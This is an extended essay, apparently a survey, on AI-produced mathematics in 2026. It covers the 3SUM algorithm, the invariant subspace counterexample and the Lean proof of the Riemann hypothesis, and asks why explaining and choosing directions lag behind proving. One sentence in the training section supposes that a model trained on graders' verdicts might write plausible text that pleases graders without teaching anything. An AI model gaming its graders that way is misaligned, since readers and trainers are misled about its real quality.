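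Researchers had made both methods slightly faster, but nobody had lowered either exponent, and most believed that nobody could. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft about these beliefs. Its main evidence is that many people had tried and failed to do better.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. They state on the first page that an internal Anthropic model discovered the algorithm. The result has no practical benefit yet, because n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n² for a billion numbers, and the algorithm has enormous hidden overhead. But the two problems are no longer evidence that dozens of others are hard.

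Earlier researchers had shown that a fast way to fill in part of a certain table would speed up solving both problems. The table is built from two collections, each with N strings of D whole numbers, where D is much smaller than N. Each entry is calculated by taking one string from each collection, multiplying the numbers in matching positions, and adding up the products. The table has N² entries, but only about N²/√D of them are needed, and these can be anywhere in the table. Calculating them one at a time takes about N²√D steps. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method calculates the whole table in slightly more than N² steps, and no method that fills in the whole table could take fewer than N².

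The new algorithm runs a version of Coppersmith's method but skips any calculation that affects only unwanted entries. The method repeatedly splits a multiplication into smaller ones, like a branching tree, and does most of its calculation at the ends of the branches. Skipping saves a lot because each wanted entry needs only one branch that no other entry uses. It shares its other branches with many entries, and each shared branch has to be calculated only once. This saving wasn't obvious in advance, since the wanted entries could together have needed nearly all of the branches. The algorithm uses the same algebraic identity at every split, which Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, and this brings the total amount of calculation well below N². Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other identities, without success.

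The model's original proof was correct but hard to read. It reinvented results that it could have cited, omitted many citations and used unnecessary algebraic language. It gave only a randomised algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams replaced this with one that makes no random choices, and extended the result to a version of the problem in which the requests for table entries arrive one at a time.

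Much of their work was for the reader's benefit. They avoid the language of tensors, which specialists would find natural, because it hides the pattern that makes the algorithm work. The first three subsections explain the older methods from scratch, and the fourth introduces the new idea. They first prove a version with convenient numbers and leave the stronger one for later. With Claude, they also generated algorithms with slightly better exponents, but left these out because they were much more complicated.

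Alman and Vassilevska Williams also explain what the result means for their field. Researchers had spent years proving that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another, mostly to show that problems were hard. They point out that, because of those same proofs, the new fast solution now gives fast solutions to other problems. With only the proof of the result, readers would have had to work this out themselves.

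The division of labour wasn't strict, since Claude also checked the main results in Lean. Few AI proofs will receive this much care. Anthropic approached two people who between them knew this family of problems and fast matrix multiplication.

Human writing may also have helped the machine. Vassilevska Williams later gave two publicly available Claude models Coppersmith's paper and notes on the same approach that her student Shyan Akmal had written by March 2023. Each model disproved a set of related conjectures, which was the main step, in less than half an hour. Without the notes, all six attempts failed. She tried each model with the notes only once, but the result suggests that writing up an idea that hasn't yet worked can help machines as well as people.

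### Repairs in bulk

OpenAI's October release was too large for two experts to rewrite. On 24 October, four mathematicians started *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a public project to improve the release's papers, which they said "can be difficult to understand" and can have incomplete citations. They invited anyone from students to professors to take part and asked for volunteers to review the revisions. Some improvements replace the proof altogether. A month after the original refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Cook (2026) noted a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

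Another response is to label papers that people do not yet fully understand. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appears on Hexagon, an online repository, with the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". The labels help readers decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the theorem. The paper lists 92 references, so AI-written papers don't always neglect earlier work.

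### Five pages signed by Claude

The best evidence against the complaints is a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. Anthropic posted it on 2 December 2026, with "Claude, Anthropic" as its author.

The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind must leave some part of a space in place. In three dimensions, a rotation about an axis moves most points but keeps the axis where it is. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation maps some line into itself, though it may stretch the line or collapse it to a point.

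This can fail in infinitely many dimensions. One example is a transformation of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. It moves every number one place to the right and puts a zero at the front. It keeps no line in place, but it sends every list that starts with zero to a list that starts with zero, so these lists form an invariant subspace. The problem was whether every transformation of such a space that never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero list alone.

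The paper constructs a transformation that has no invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that this transformation is the limit of a sequence. Each transformation in the sequence has invariant subspaces and extends a finite-dimensional transformation that turns everything into zero if applied enough times. To prove that the limit has no invariant subspace, the paper supposes that it has one and derives a contradiction.

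The paper also credits its main predecessor. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results, which produced a transformation without any *hyperinvariant* subspace (a subspace kept in place by every transformation that commutes with the original one). This was an easier goal, because such a transformation may still have ordinary invariant subspaces. OpenAI's construction kept its building blocks separate, whereas Claude linked copies of the same block through small disturbances. The internal model had its proof by 14 November.

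Readers had good reason to check the argument carefully. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, but a gap turned up within days and they withdrew it. Five days after Claude's paper appeared, Lausson (2026) reported in *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience* that Terence Tao had read the proof line by line in a video of more than an hour. Tao accepted it, though he was wary of computer verification.

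The Lean version doesn't remove the need for such readings. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three separate checking programs, and confirms that the formal statement is about the right kind of space. But the formal and printed arguments differ in places. Matemáticas y sus fronteras mentions that a factor of two appears in only one of them, and that the sequence in the Lean version converges in a weaker sense.

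Tao's reading is good evidence that an expert can follow the paper in one sitting, but weaker evidence that the paper is clearly written, since he is among the best analysts alive and spent more than twelve minutes a page on it. Anthropic's researchers had also worked with Claude to improve the text after confirming the argument. To learn how well Claude wrote without help, one would have to compare the first draft with the published version.

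### Are short counterexamples easier to explain?

A computer can quickly check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but the check need not show how somebody would find the formula. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, July 2026) sets out to explain the counterexample. An explicit counterexample may be the purest case of a definition that appears at the start, like (2p + 2)/(p + 2) on a larger scale.

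A second post two weeks later had a more cautious title, *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (Tao, 2026). It deals with a conjecture about signals, such as sounds. Suppose one makes finitely many copies of a signal, each with a different combination of a delay and a shift of all its frequencies by the same amount. The conjecture was that these copies, added together at various volumes, can never cancel out completely. The counterexample is a signal whose copies do cancel. Its statement takes a few lines, but Tao only partly explained why such a signal exists.

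Brevity helps because people have to read an argument before they can explain it, and a five-page proof is a far better starting point than the 17 million lines of Lean that came with the Riemann hypothesis. But a longer proof can be easier to explain if it depends on one idea. The paper on 3SUM is much longer than five pages, yet one sentence is enough to state its central idea, which is to skip unnecessary calculations.

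### Whether the weakness will last

Some argue that exposition will remain a human strength because no program can check it. Sanderson writes that there "will never be Lean for motivated explanations". According to Panidapu, Tao calls digesting proofs "subjective and human-paced", and therefore much harder to automate than generating or verifying them. If models improve fastest where a computer can score their work, they should improve more slowly at exposition.

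However, much of the bad writing may reflect what people asked for. First Proof asked for a correct proof, and a system gained little by explaining its idea. Hart's models fixed many of their faults after one round of comments, so they could evidently write better than they first did. But those comments came from an expert who had read every line, and he had to ask for the improvements. Pixton asks models to explain papers to him and still found them poor at it in August 2026, so asking for an explanation was not always enough to get a good one.

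Training could close more of the gap than Sanderson's remark suggests, partly by using his own test. For each new idea in a text, he asks whether the reader can tell where it came from, and he considers this close enough to a yes-or-no question. A company could collect many such answers from mathematicians and train a model to write text that passes the test. The model might learn to write plausible stories that please its graders without teaching them anything. But companies already train models on people's judgements of other writing, and I see no reason why mathematics should be an exception.

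Even if a model explained a difficult theory perfectly, a reader would still need weeks to absorb it. The pace of human reading limits how quickly mathematicians can understand new results, but that isn't a weakness in how machines write.

The 3SUM proof would make a good test, since both the model's original and an expert rewrite exist. Researchers could ask a current model to rewrite the original for the same readers, then give each version to different computer scientists without naming its author. Readers who understood the proof should be able to explain the main idea from memory and adapt it to a related problem. If the model's readers did as well as those of Alman and Vassilevska Williams, it would have passed a much more demanding test of exposition than being graded for clarity.

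### Credit for explaining

The academic rewards for exposition have long been poor. Gowers edited *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, whose fourth part introduces more than two dozen fields of research. In an interview that Sanderson quotes, Gowers estimates that the editing took half his working time for about five years, and says he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without a Fields Medal. Sanderson proposes that new and compelling motivated explanations earn academic credit similar to what proofs of open problems have earned in the past. He admits that he has an obvious interest in this, though his income comes from outside universities. He means work that may require deep expertise to appreciate, rather than popularisation.

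Others want credit for different kinds of work. Morris (2026), in *Let’s stop writing papers…*, suggests that mathematicians write fewer papers and spend more time on surveys, encyclopaedias and selecting the new results that deserve attention. He concedes that he will keep writing papers, partly because his chances of a permanent job depend on them. Stange and Harriss (2026), in *Illustration beyond Proof*, argue for mathematical illustration, including computer graphics. A difficulty for all these proposals is that hiring committees can count theorems more easily than they can judge explanations.

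STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already adopted new rules for its 2027 meeting. Its main worry, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them, so they might be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. Each author may therefore submit at most five papers, the organisers post all submissions publicly under their authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains it. The call for papers also requires every listed author to be human.

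According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover why the problem matters, the main ideas of the proof and the hardest steps. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but one of them must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but if they do and find it poor, they may reject the paper for that reason alone.

STOC received 1,665 submissions despite the rules, according to its public list. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, after about 800 in each of the previous two years. The video is more of a safeguard than a reward for clear explanation, because reviewers still mainly judge the paper and give no credit for explaining someone else's theorem, however well. An author could also rehearse a talk that a model had written. A few live questions would test understanding better, but the committee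 would have to ask them about more than 1,600 papers.

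## The Riemann hypothesis proof, stage by stage

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic and former junior fellow at Harvard, posted a four-page note saying that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only source code in Lean. The code runs to about 17 million lines. Because the proof came so far ahead of any explanation, one can look at each kind of work separately and ask who did it and how well.

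### What the hypothesis says about primes

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the error at a million can't exceed about 550, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* For primes below x, the limit is √x ln x/(8π). At a trillion, that is about 1.1 million, compared with a count of 37.6 billion primes.

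Checking examples could never have settled the matter. The estimate is always too high up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that it is too low somewhere near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

The hypothesis itself is about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum has a finite value only when s is greater than 1, but in 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The first of these is at about 1/2 + 14.13i.

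Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, whose height grows roughly like x raised to the zero's real part. The weak form that OpenAI's model proved in October still allowed errors of around x^(7/8). When x is a trillion, that is about 32 billion, nearly as large as the count itself.

The generalised hypothesis makes the same claim about similar sums, called Dirichlet L-functions. One of them is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …, which governs how evenly the primes split between those that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and those that leave remainder 3. Below 100 there are 11 of the first kind and 13 of the second. Some mathematicians use the name for a claim about a much broader family of functions, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that this proof covers only Dirichlet L-functions.

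### Choosing a problem that few people were trying

Riemann had already asked the question, so Alpöge and Claude only had to decide to attempt it, which was not an obvious choice. In May, *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) described the problem as so intimidating that hardly anyone worked on it. Forecasters on Metaculus in July expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis eventually, and had tried to learn every tool that might help.

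A model worked very differently on an earlier result, when nobody guided it. In August, Claude increased the share of zeros proven to lie on the line with real part 1/2. Anthropic reported that the person running it mostly sent messages such as "keep going". According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches. But even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not rule out exceptions, since a few zeros among infinitely many can make up 0% of the total. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, saw "no pathway" from those methods to the full hypothesis. He may well have been right, since the November proof took a different approach.

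### Fifty years of number theory

The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Volunteers who analysed the Lean code found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's main library (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*).

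Claude seems to have supplied much of this knowledge. Alpöge says he has little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, which are among the most important objects in the proof. Claude had to make theories from distant parts of the subject work together, which is much stronger evidence of command of the literature than finding a reference. It doesn't show that Claude could teach those theories, and Alpöge was still learning them when he made the announcement.

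### From polynomials to whole numbers

The main idea comes from a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians proved long ago. That version includes the 2√p bound for equations such as y² = x³ − x when numbers are replaced by their remainders after division by a prime p. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove such bounds.

Stepanov bounded the number of solutions by constructing a non-zero polynomial with a repeated root at each one. A non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root m times, there are at most d/m solutions.

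Something similar works for whole numbers, with divisibility in place of roots. If a non-zero whole number below a trillion is divisible by every prime in some set, the product of those primes must also be below a trillion. If the number is divisible by the fourth power of each prime, the product must be below 1,000. *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, miho's summary of the proof for the Czech site Root.cz, describes a central idea of this sort, in which the proof constructs objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size.

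The hard part is getting the repetition. Differentiating a polynomial shows whether it has a repeated root, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The proof uses theta lifts instead. A theta function is an infinite sum such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, whose exponents are the square numbers. A theta lift uses functions like this to turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. The proof applies a chain of theta lifts, each of which plays the role of one more repetition of a root.

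The chain leads to an upper bound on sums over primes. The basic sum is

G(X) = Σ Λ(n)(X/n − 1) − X ln X + (1 + γ)X,

where n runs from 1 to X and γ is about 0.577. Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. The terms after the sum remove its predictable growth and leave only the waves from the zeros. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, explains how the proof uses combinations of such sums. For any small positive ε, it bounds a suitable combination by x^(1/2 + 9ε) at every x between Y and Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes.

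If ε is small enough, a zero with real part above 1/2 would produce waves that eventually rise past this limit, so no such zero can exist. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so none can lie to the left of the line either.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a determinant that OpenAI announced that day, and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis. In the extracts Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He says that after that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

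Alpöge thought one of Claude's suggestions would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". To bound a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X theta lifts. The length of the chain has to grow with X, and for primes up to a million it is about a thousand lifts.

Choosing the length of the chain turned a vague analogy into something Claude could try to prove, which makes it a small example of asking a good question. But Alpöge had recognised Stepanov's argument as the right model and had chosen the setting. By First Proof's standards, this work was guided, not autonomous. According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine likewise contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's mostly single-prompt results in October.

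This account comes from Alpöge, who wrote it days after the discovery and works for the company that makes Claude. Nobody knows whether Claude could have found the route without him, or whether another number theorist could have guided it as well. One could test this by giving the same model only the October literature and the statement of the hypothesis, though any newer model might have learned the proof in training.

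### How people checked 17 million lines

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared "full confidence" in the proof. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the statement.

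Buzzard first asked whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined its wording. It takes one line: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s isn't one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s isn't 1, then s has real part 1/2.

The second question was whether the code compiled, and dozens of people reported that it did. The third was whether it proved the stated theorem rather than a similar-looking one. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

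The fourth was whether the proof might exploit a bug in Lean. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The volunteers ran these checks on an exported copy of the proof that couldn't execute any code, in case the original contained something malicious. The copy takes up about 62 gigabytes, but Sutherland found that the fastest checker could check it in under four minutes on a large machine. A few older checkers couldn't read the file, so they neither accepted nor rejected the proof.

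The communities certified the Riemann hypothesis itself. The generalised version needed more care because Alpöge's code uses its own wording for it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through this wording clause by clause. The statement covers only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. Without the strict inequality it would be false, because the sum over odd numbers, 1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + …, is also a Dirichlet L-function and has a zero at about 9.06i, whose real part is 0. This theorem also passed Sutherland's comparison.

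### A new theory or a new combination

Alpöge and Claude started from Stepanov's argument, which had avoided most of the geometry in Weil's work on the simpler version. Many people had expected a proof to require a new theory. Weil's work had led to schemes, and for decades Alain Connes and others looked for a geometry of the whole numbers in which Weil's proof would also work.

On the evidence so far, the proof is a new combination of known theories, with at least one construction that surprised an expert. Theta lifts, Galois representations and the other main tools already existed, but using a chain whose length grows with X seems to be new. Early reactions from number theorists were consistent with this assessment. According to Torres, Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano talked to Scientific American about what the new ideas could make possible in their field, which is different from saying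 that the proof already contains a new theory.

On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems, called totally real and CM fields, an early sign that the method will be useful elsewhere. An independent check the next day confirmed that the Lean code compiles, but the code assumes three published theorems as axioms, and people still have to confirm that it states them correctly, miho reports. If mathematicians eventually use long chains of lifts on problems unrelated to zeros, they may come to see the chains as the start of a theory.

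### Trying to make it readable

Exposition was by far the weakest part of the work in November. Only one of the more than 175,000 Lean files contained any comments. Alpöge also had an English version, which he said was more than 250,000 pages long. Its Theorem 1 began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. He thought it inappropriate to publish such "slop". A few days later he called the page count a joke and said he had deliberately made the text as long as he could. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, still far more than anyone could read.

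Volunteers first tried to shorten the Lean code by deleting everything the final theorem didn't use. This removed at most about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a complete rewrite he had made with colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original, and a longer edition has more documentation and a guide for readers. According to Jay, an ordinary computer can build the compact edition in an hour or two, while the original takes 21 hours on a powerful machine.

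Jay also estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this assumes the 250,000-page figure, so it isn't very reliable. The rewrite is more interesting as evidence about canonicalisation, at which Bessis had judged AI almost useless earlier in the year. Claude and a few people removed an enormous amount of repetition in five days. That doesn't show that other mathematicians would want to reuse the remaining definitions, and shorter code can even be harder to follow.

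Others have tried to explain the argument in ordinary language. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It covers only the original zeta function and works through the simplest case in full. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright. The Lean proof guarantees that the theorem is true, but a reader of the guide can't yet follow the argument from beginning to end.

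| Version | Date in 2026 | Length | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 20 November | about 17 million lines | complete and checked |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 22 November | 265 pages | relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses |
| Compact Lean proof | 25 November | about 76,000 lines | complete and checked |
| Readable Lean proof | 25 November | about 300,000 lines | complete and checked |
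| Bartosz Naskręcki's account | by early December | 1,155 pages | largely AI-written, no full human review |
| rh-lean-roadmap's account | by early December | 1,687 pages | largely AI-written, no full human review |

Models can explain some of this subject well. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is an interactive introduction that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote for Casey Dunn of Yale. Its explanation of the zeta function is clear and well paced, and it often warns readers about likely misunderstandings. People have been explaining the zeta function for more than a century, so the model had plenty of good examples to learn from, but nobody had ever explained a chain of √X theta lifts.

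### Is an answer enough?

After the announcement, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true." McBurnett (2026) quotes him in the essay *After the heroes* and argues that mathematicians should now give more credit for understanding proofs and less for finding them first.

De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it has to give them insight. On this view, Alpöge and Claude established that the hypothesis is true but did not prove it. A strange consequence of this definition is that the same argument could become a proof next year, with no change to its steps, because somebody had understood it.

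Mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and from 20 November those theorems no longer needed that assumption, so "empty" is also too strong a word. Nobody needs to understand the new proof to use them. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that people also hoped a proof would explain why the primes behave as they do.

Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, and Masullo says that it is far from ready, according to Mowshowitz. Mathematicians can't rely on Masullo's argument as they can on Alpöge's, although Masullo's is the only one of the two they can read so far.

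Others expect understanding to follow. Alpöge predicted that people would simplify the proof enormously, perhaps at once, and promised to write it up properly. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, thinks that extracting the ideas will take years. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the event to Move 37, the move by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo that astonished professional Go players in 2016. Players later learned from studying AlphaGo's games, but they had complete games to study and already knew how to read the board.

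Buzzard made his remark within days of the announcement, and events so far fit the hopeful view better than it might suggest. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. But a talk can convey the strategy while leaving out most of the argument, and the long written accounts still need human reviewers. Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses offer a rough way to track progress. Once somebody has proved each of them in terms a number theorist can read, there will be a human account of why the primes obey Riemann's rule, at least for the original zeta function.

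## Why the stages differ, and what that does to the pace of research

Computers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release, but two weeks later there was still no complete account that a number theorist could read and trust. Gaps like this have three possible explanations, which could all be partly right: how companies train models, what published mathematics leaves out, and which abilities people choose to measure.

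### Training on answers a program can check

Companies improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a good score. Suppose a program gives the model a problem with a known answer and has it write 100 solutions. The program compares each final answer with the known one and finds that eight match. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make those eight solutions more likely and the other 92 less likely. After many thousands of problems, habits such as testing a special case or rereading a calculation become more common, although nobody described them to the model.

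Reinforcement learning requires checking that takes little time and computation, because training uses a huge number of scores. Some attempts also have to succeed, or there is nothing to reinforce. Proofs in Lean and problems with numerical answers can meet both conditions. But Lean checks only correctness, and *From Solvers to Research* points out that novelty and significance need separate evidence. It may take decades to see how valuable a definition is.

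If this explanation is right, models should be best at answering questions, and better at finding lemmas than at posing questions that interest people. Both predictions fit the evidence so far, as does the timing of models' discoveries. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on whether discovery has sped up, recalls that in April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was asking why models that had memorised nearly every known fact had made no discoveries. METR, which evaluates AI systems, suggests that models may have begun making discoveries because companies started training them on real outcomes as well as human writing.

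In the same note, however, METR examined seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, most of which allow a program to score each attempt. None had clearly accelerated by August 2026, whereas mathematics probably had. The chess program Stockfish, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in that rate. Companies may be keeping some algorithmic discoveries secret, but they have little reason to hide improvements in chess.

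It is also unclear why the benefits of this training extend to long proofs but much less to choosing a research direction. No program scores long proofs in ordinary prose, yet models have become good at writing them, so what they learn from checkable problems evidently carries over to some other work. Companies could investigate the difference by testing the same model on all five kinds of work before and after reinforcement learning.

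### What finished papers leave out

Another explanation is that models' training data contains too little about how mathematicians do research. According to *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, research passes through "intuition, false starts, partial computations, informal reasoning" before it becomes a polished proof. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* (2026) notes that a paper selects one coherent argument from this process, while much of the rest stays in notebooks, conversations, drafts and people's memories. Training on papers therefore exposes a model to many successful arguments but few decisions to abandon one.

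The most detailed evidence comes from Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*. They ran an AI system on one problem from 16 June to 24 July. A GPT model did the mathematics and a Claude agent did the computing.

The problem starts with a table of numbers. The goal is to give each row and each column a plus or minus sign so that, when every entry is multiplied by the signs of its row and column, the total is as large as possible. Finding the best signs is very hard for large tables. An easier version replaces the signs with arrows of length one, which can point in any direction in a space with many dimensions, and multiplies each entry by the cosine of the angle between its row's arrow and its column's arrow. The best total in the easier version is at least as large as in the original. The Grothendieck constant is the limit on how many times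 larger it can be, and mathematicians knew that it lay between 1.6769 and 1.7822.

The system first tried to lower the upper limit by finding better ways to turn arrows back into signs. Six approaches failed for the same reason. The system recorded each failure and started on a seventh approach.

The researchers then told the system to prove that the obstacle was unavoidable. By an existing theorem, methods of this kind can get arbitrarily close to the true constant, so a limit on how well they can do is also a lower bound on the constant. The original instructions had suggested this idea, but the system hadn't connected the idea with its failures. After further redirections, it proved that the constant is at least 6π/11, or about 1.7136. Experts judged central steps of the proof novel.

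Li and colleagues conclude that the system was very good at carrying out a plan but much less reliable at choosing one. People gave it about 40 instructions during the run and left almost all of the technical work to it.

The system also kept poor track of its earlier results. Each session began from a summary, which the system rewrote roughly 200 times. Early on, it built a quick way to estimate bounds and noted that the estimates were safe only for exploration. Later summaries left out the warning, and in session 44 one of these estimates became the record upper bound. A criterion the system had proved in session 8 would have exposed the mistake, but the system had lost it and had to prove it again before withdrawing the record 25 days later.

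Li and colleagues argue that their explanation predicts this failure. Finished papers state results and leave out doubts, so a model trained on them should gradually drop doubts as it rewrites its own notes. But they made the prediction after seeing the failure. They also mention that people retelling information show the same bias, so the cause may simply be repeated summarising.

A better test is to train a model on records of unfinished work and see whether it gets better at choosing directions. The unfinished notes helped two Claude models with 3SUM, which suggests that such records are useful, but the models read them as part of the question, not during training. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* proposes keeping reusable records of whole investigations, including failed attempts and exactly what each one ruled out. Researchers could use a large collection of these as the training data.

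Models see an enormous number of failures during reinforcement learning, but they have seen far fewer projects in which somebody works for months and then decides to change the question. Li and colleagues add that long projects are expensive to run during training and seldom produce a clear success to reward. For projects this long, it is hard to separate the effect of having few records to learn from and the effect of having few clear successes to reward.

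The explanation also works less well for exposition, because models have read many textbooks and surveys, which are finished works written to explain. Missing records might account for models' failure to say where an idea came from, but not for undefined symbols or badly paced proofs.

### What companies measure

The gap may also look larger than it is because people mostly test what they can grade. Greg Burnham argues in a May 2026 newsletter, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, that new tests of reasoning will have to give up at least one convenient feature, such as short tasks or easy grading. Mathematical tests have mostly kept easy grading, so companies have plenty of results to announce about answering questions and very few about building theories. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems, proofs and refutations the "countable part of mathematics".

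The same preference can influence what people choose to research. The Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on AI and mathematics, warns that companies' involvement could lead people to choose questions for "their amenability to A.I. methods and models" rather than for their deeper significance, according to a press report reproduced by New Savanna (2026).

If the gap is an artefact, it should shrink when people test the neglected stages just as carefully, but so far it hasn't. Models scored close to chance in the test of research taste on AI safety proposals, and none met Epoch's standard for its own staff's work. Both tests came from outside mathematics, so a mathematical test of conjectures or definitions, as careful as First Proof, would be more informative.

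The Grothendieck project is stronger evidence that the gap is real. The same people watched one system both choose directions and carry them out, on a problem where no program could score its progress. Pixton, too, judges models by whether they help with his own research. But selective publicity probably exaggerates the gap, because it hides how often AI fails at answering questions.

### Why a large gain becomes a small one

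AI can make one part of research much faster and still have little effect on the whole. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI does a share p of the work s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − p, while the affected part now takes p/s. The total speed-up is therefore

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI does 30% of the work ten times as fast, the total speed-up is 1/(0.7 + 0.3/10), or about 1.37. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 73. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would take 70 days.

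| Share of work affected | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10.00 |

This helps explain why Pixton estimates that LLMs speed up his research by no more than about 15%. They save him a lot of time on coding and searching the literature, but these were never a large part of his work. His progress is limited mainly by his understanding, which depends mostly on how long he spends thinking about the mathematics or discussing it with other mathematicians.

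In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports being about 50% more productive, even though AI can often do in a few minutes what used to take hours. The post compares this with flying from London to Rome. A plane ten times as fast would cut the total travel time by much less than a factor of ten, because travellers would still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

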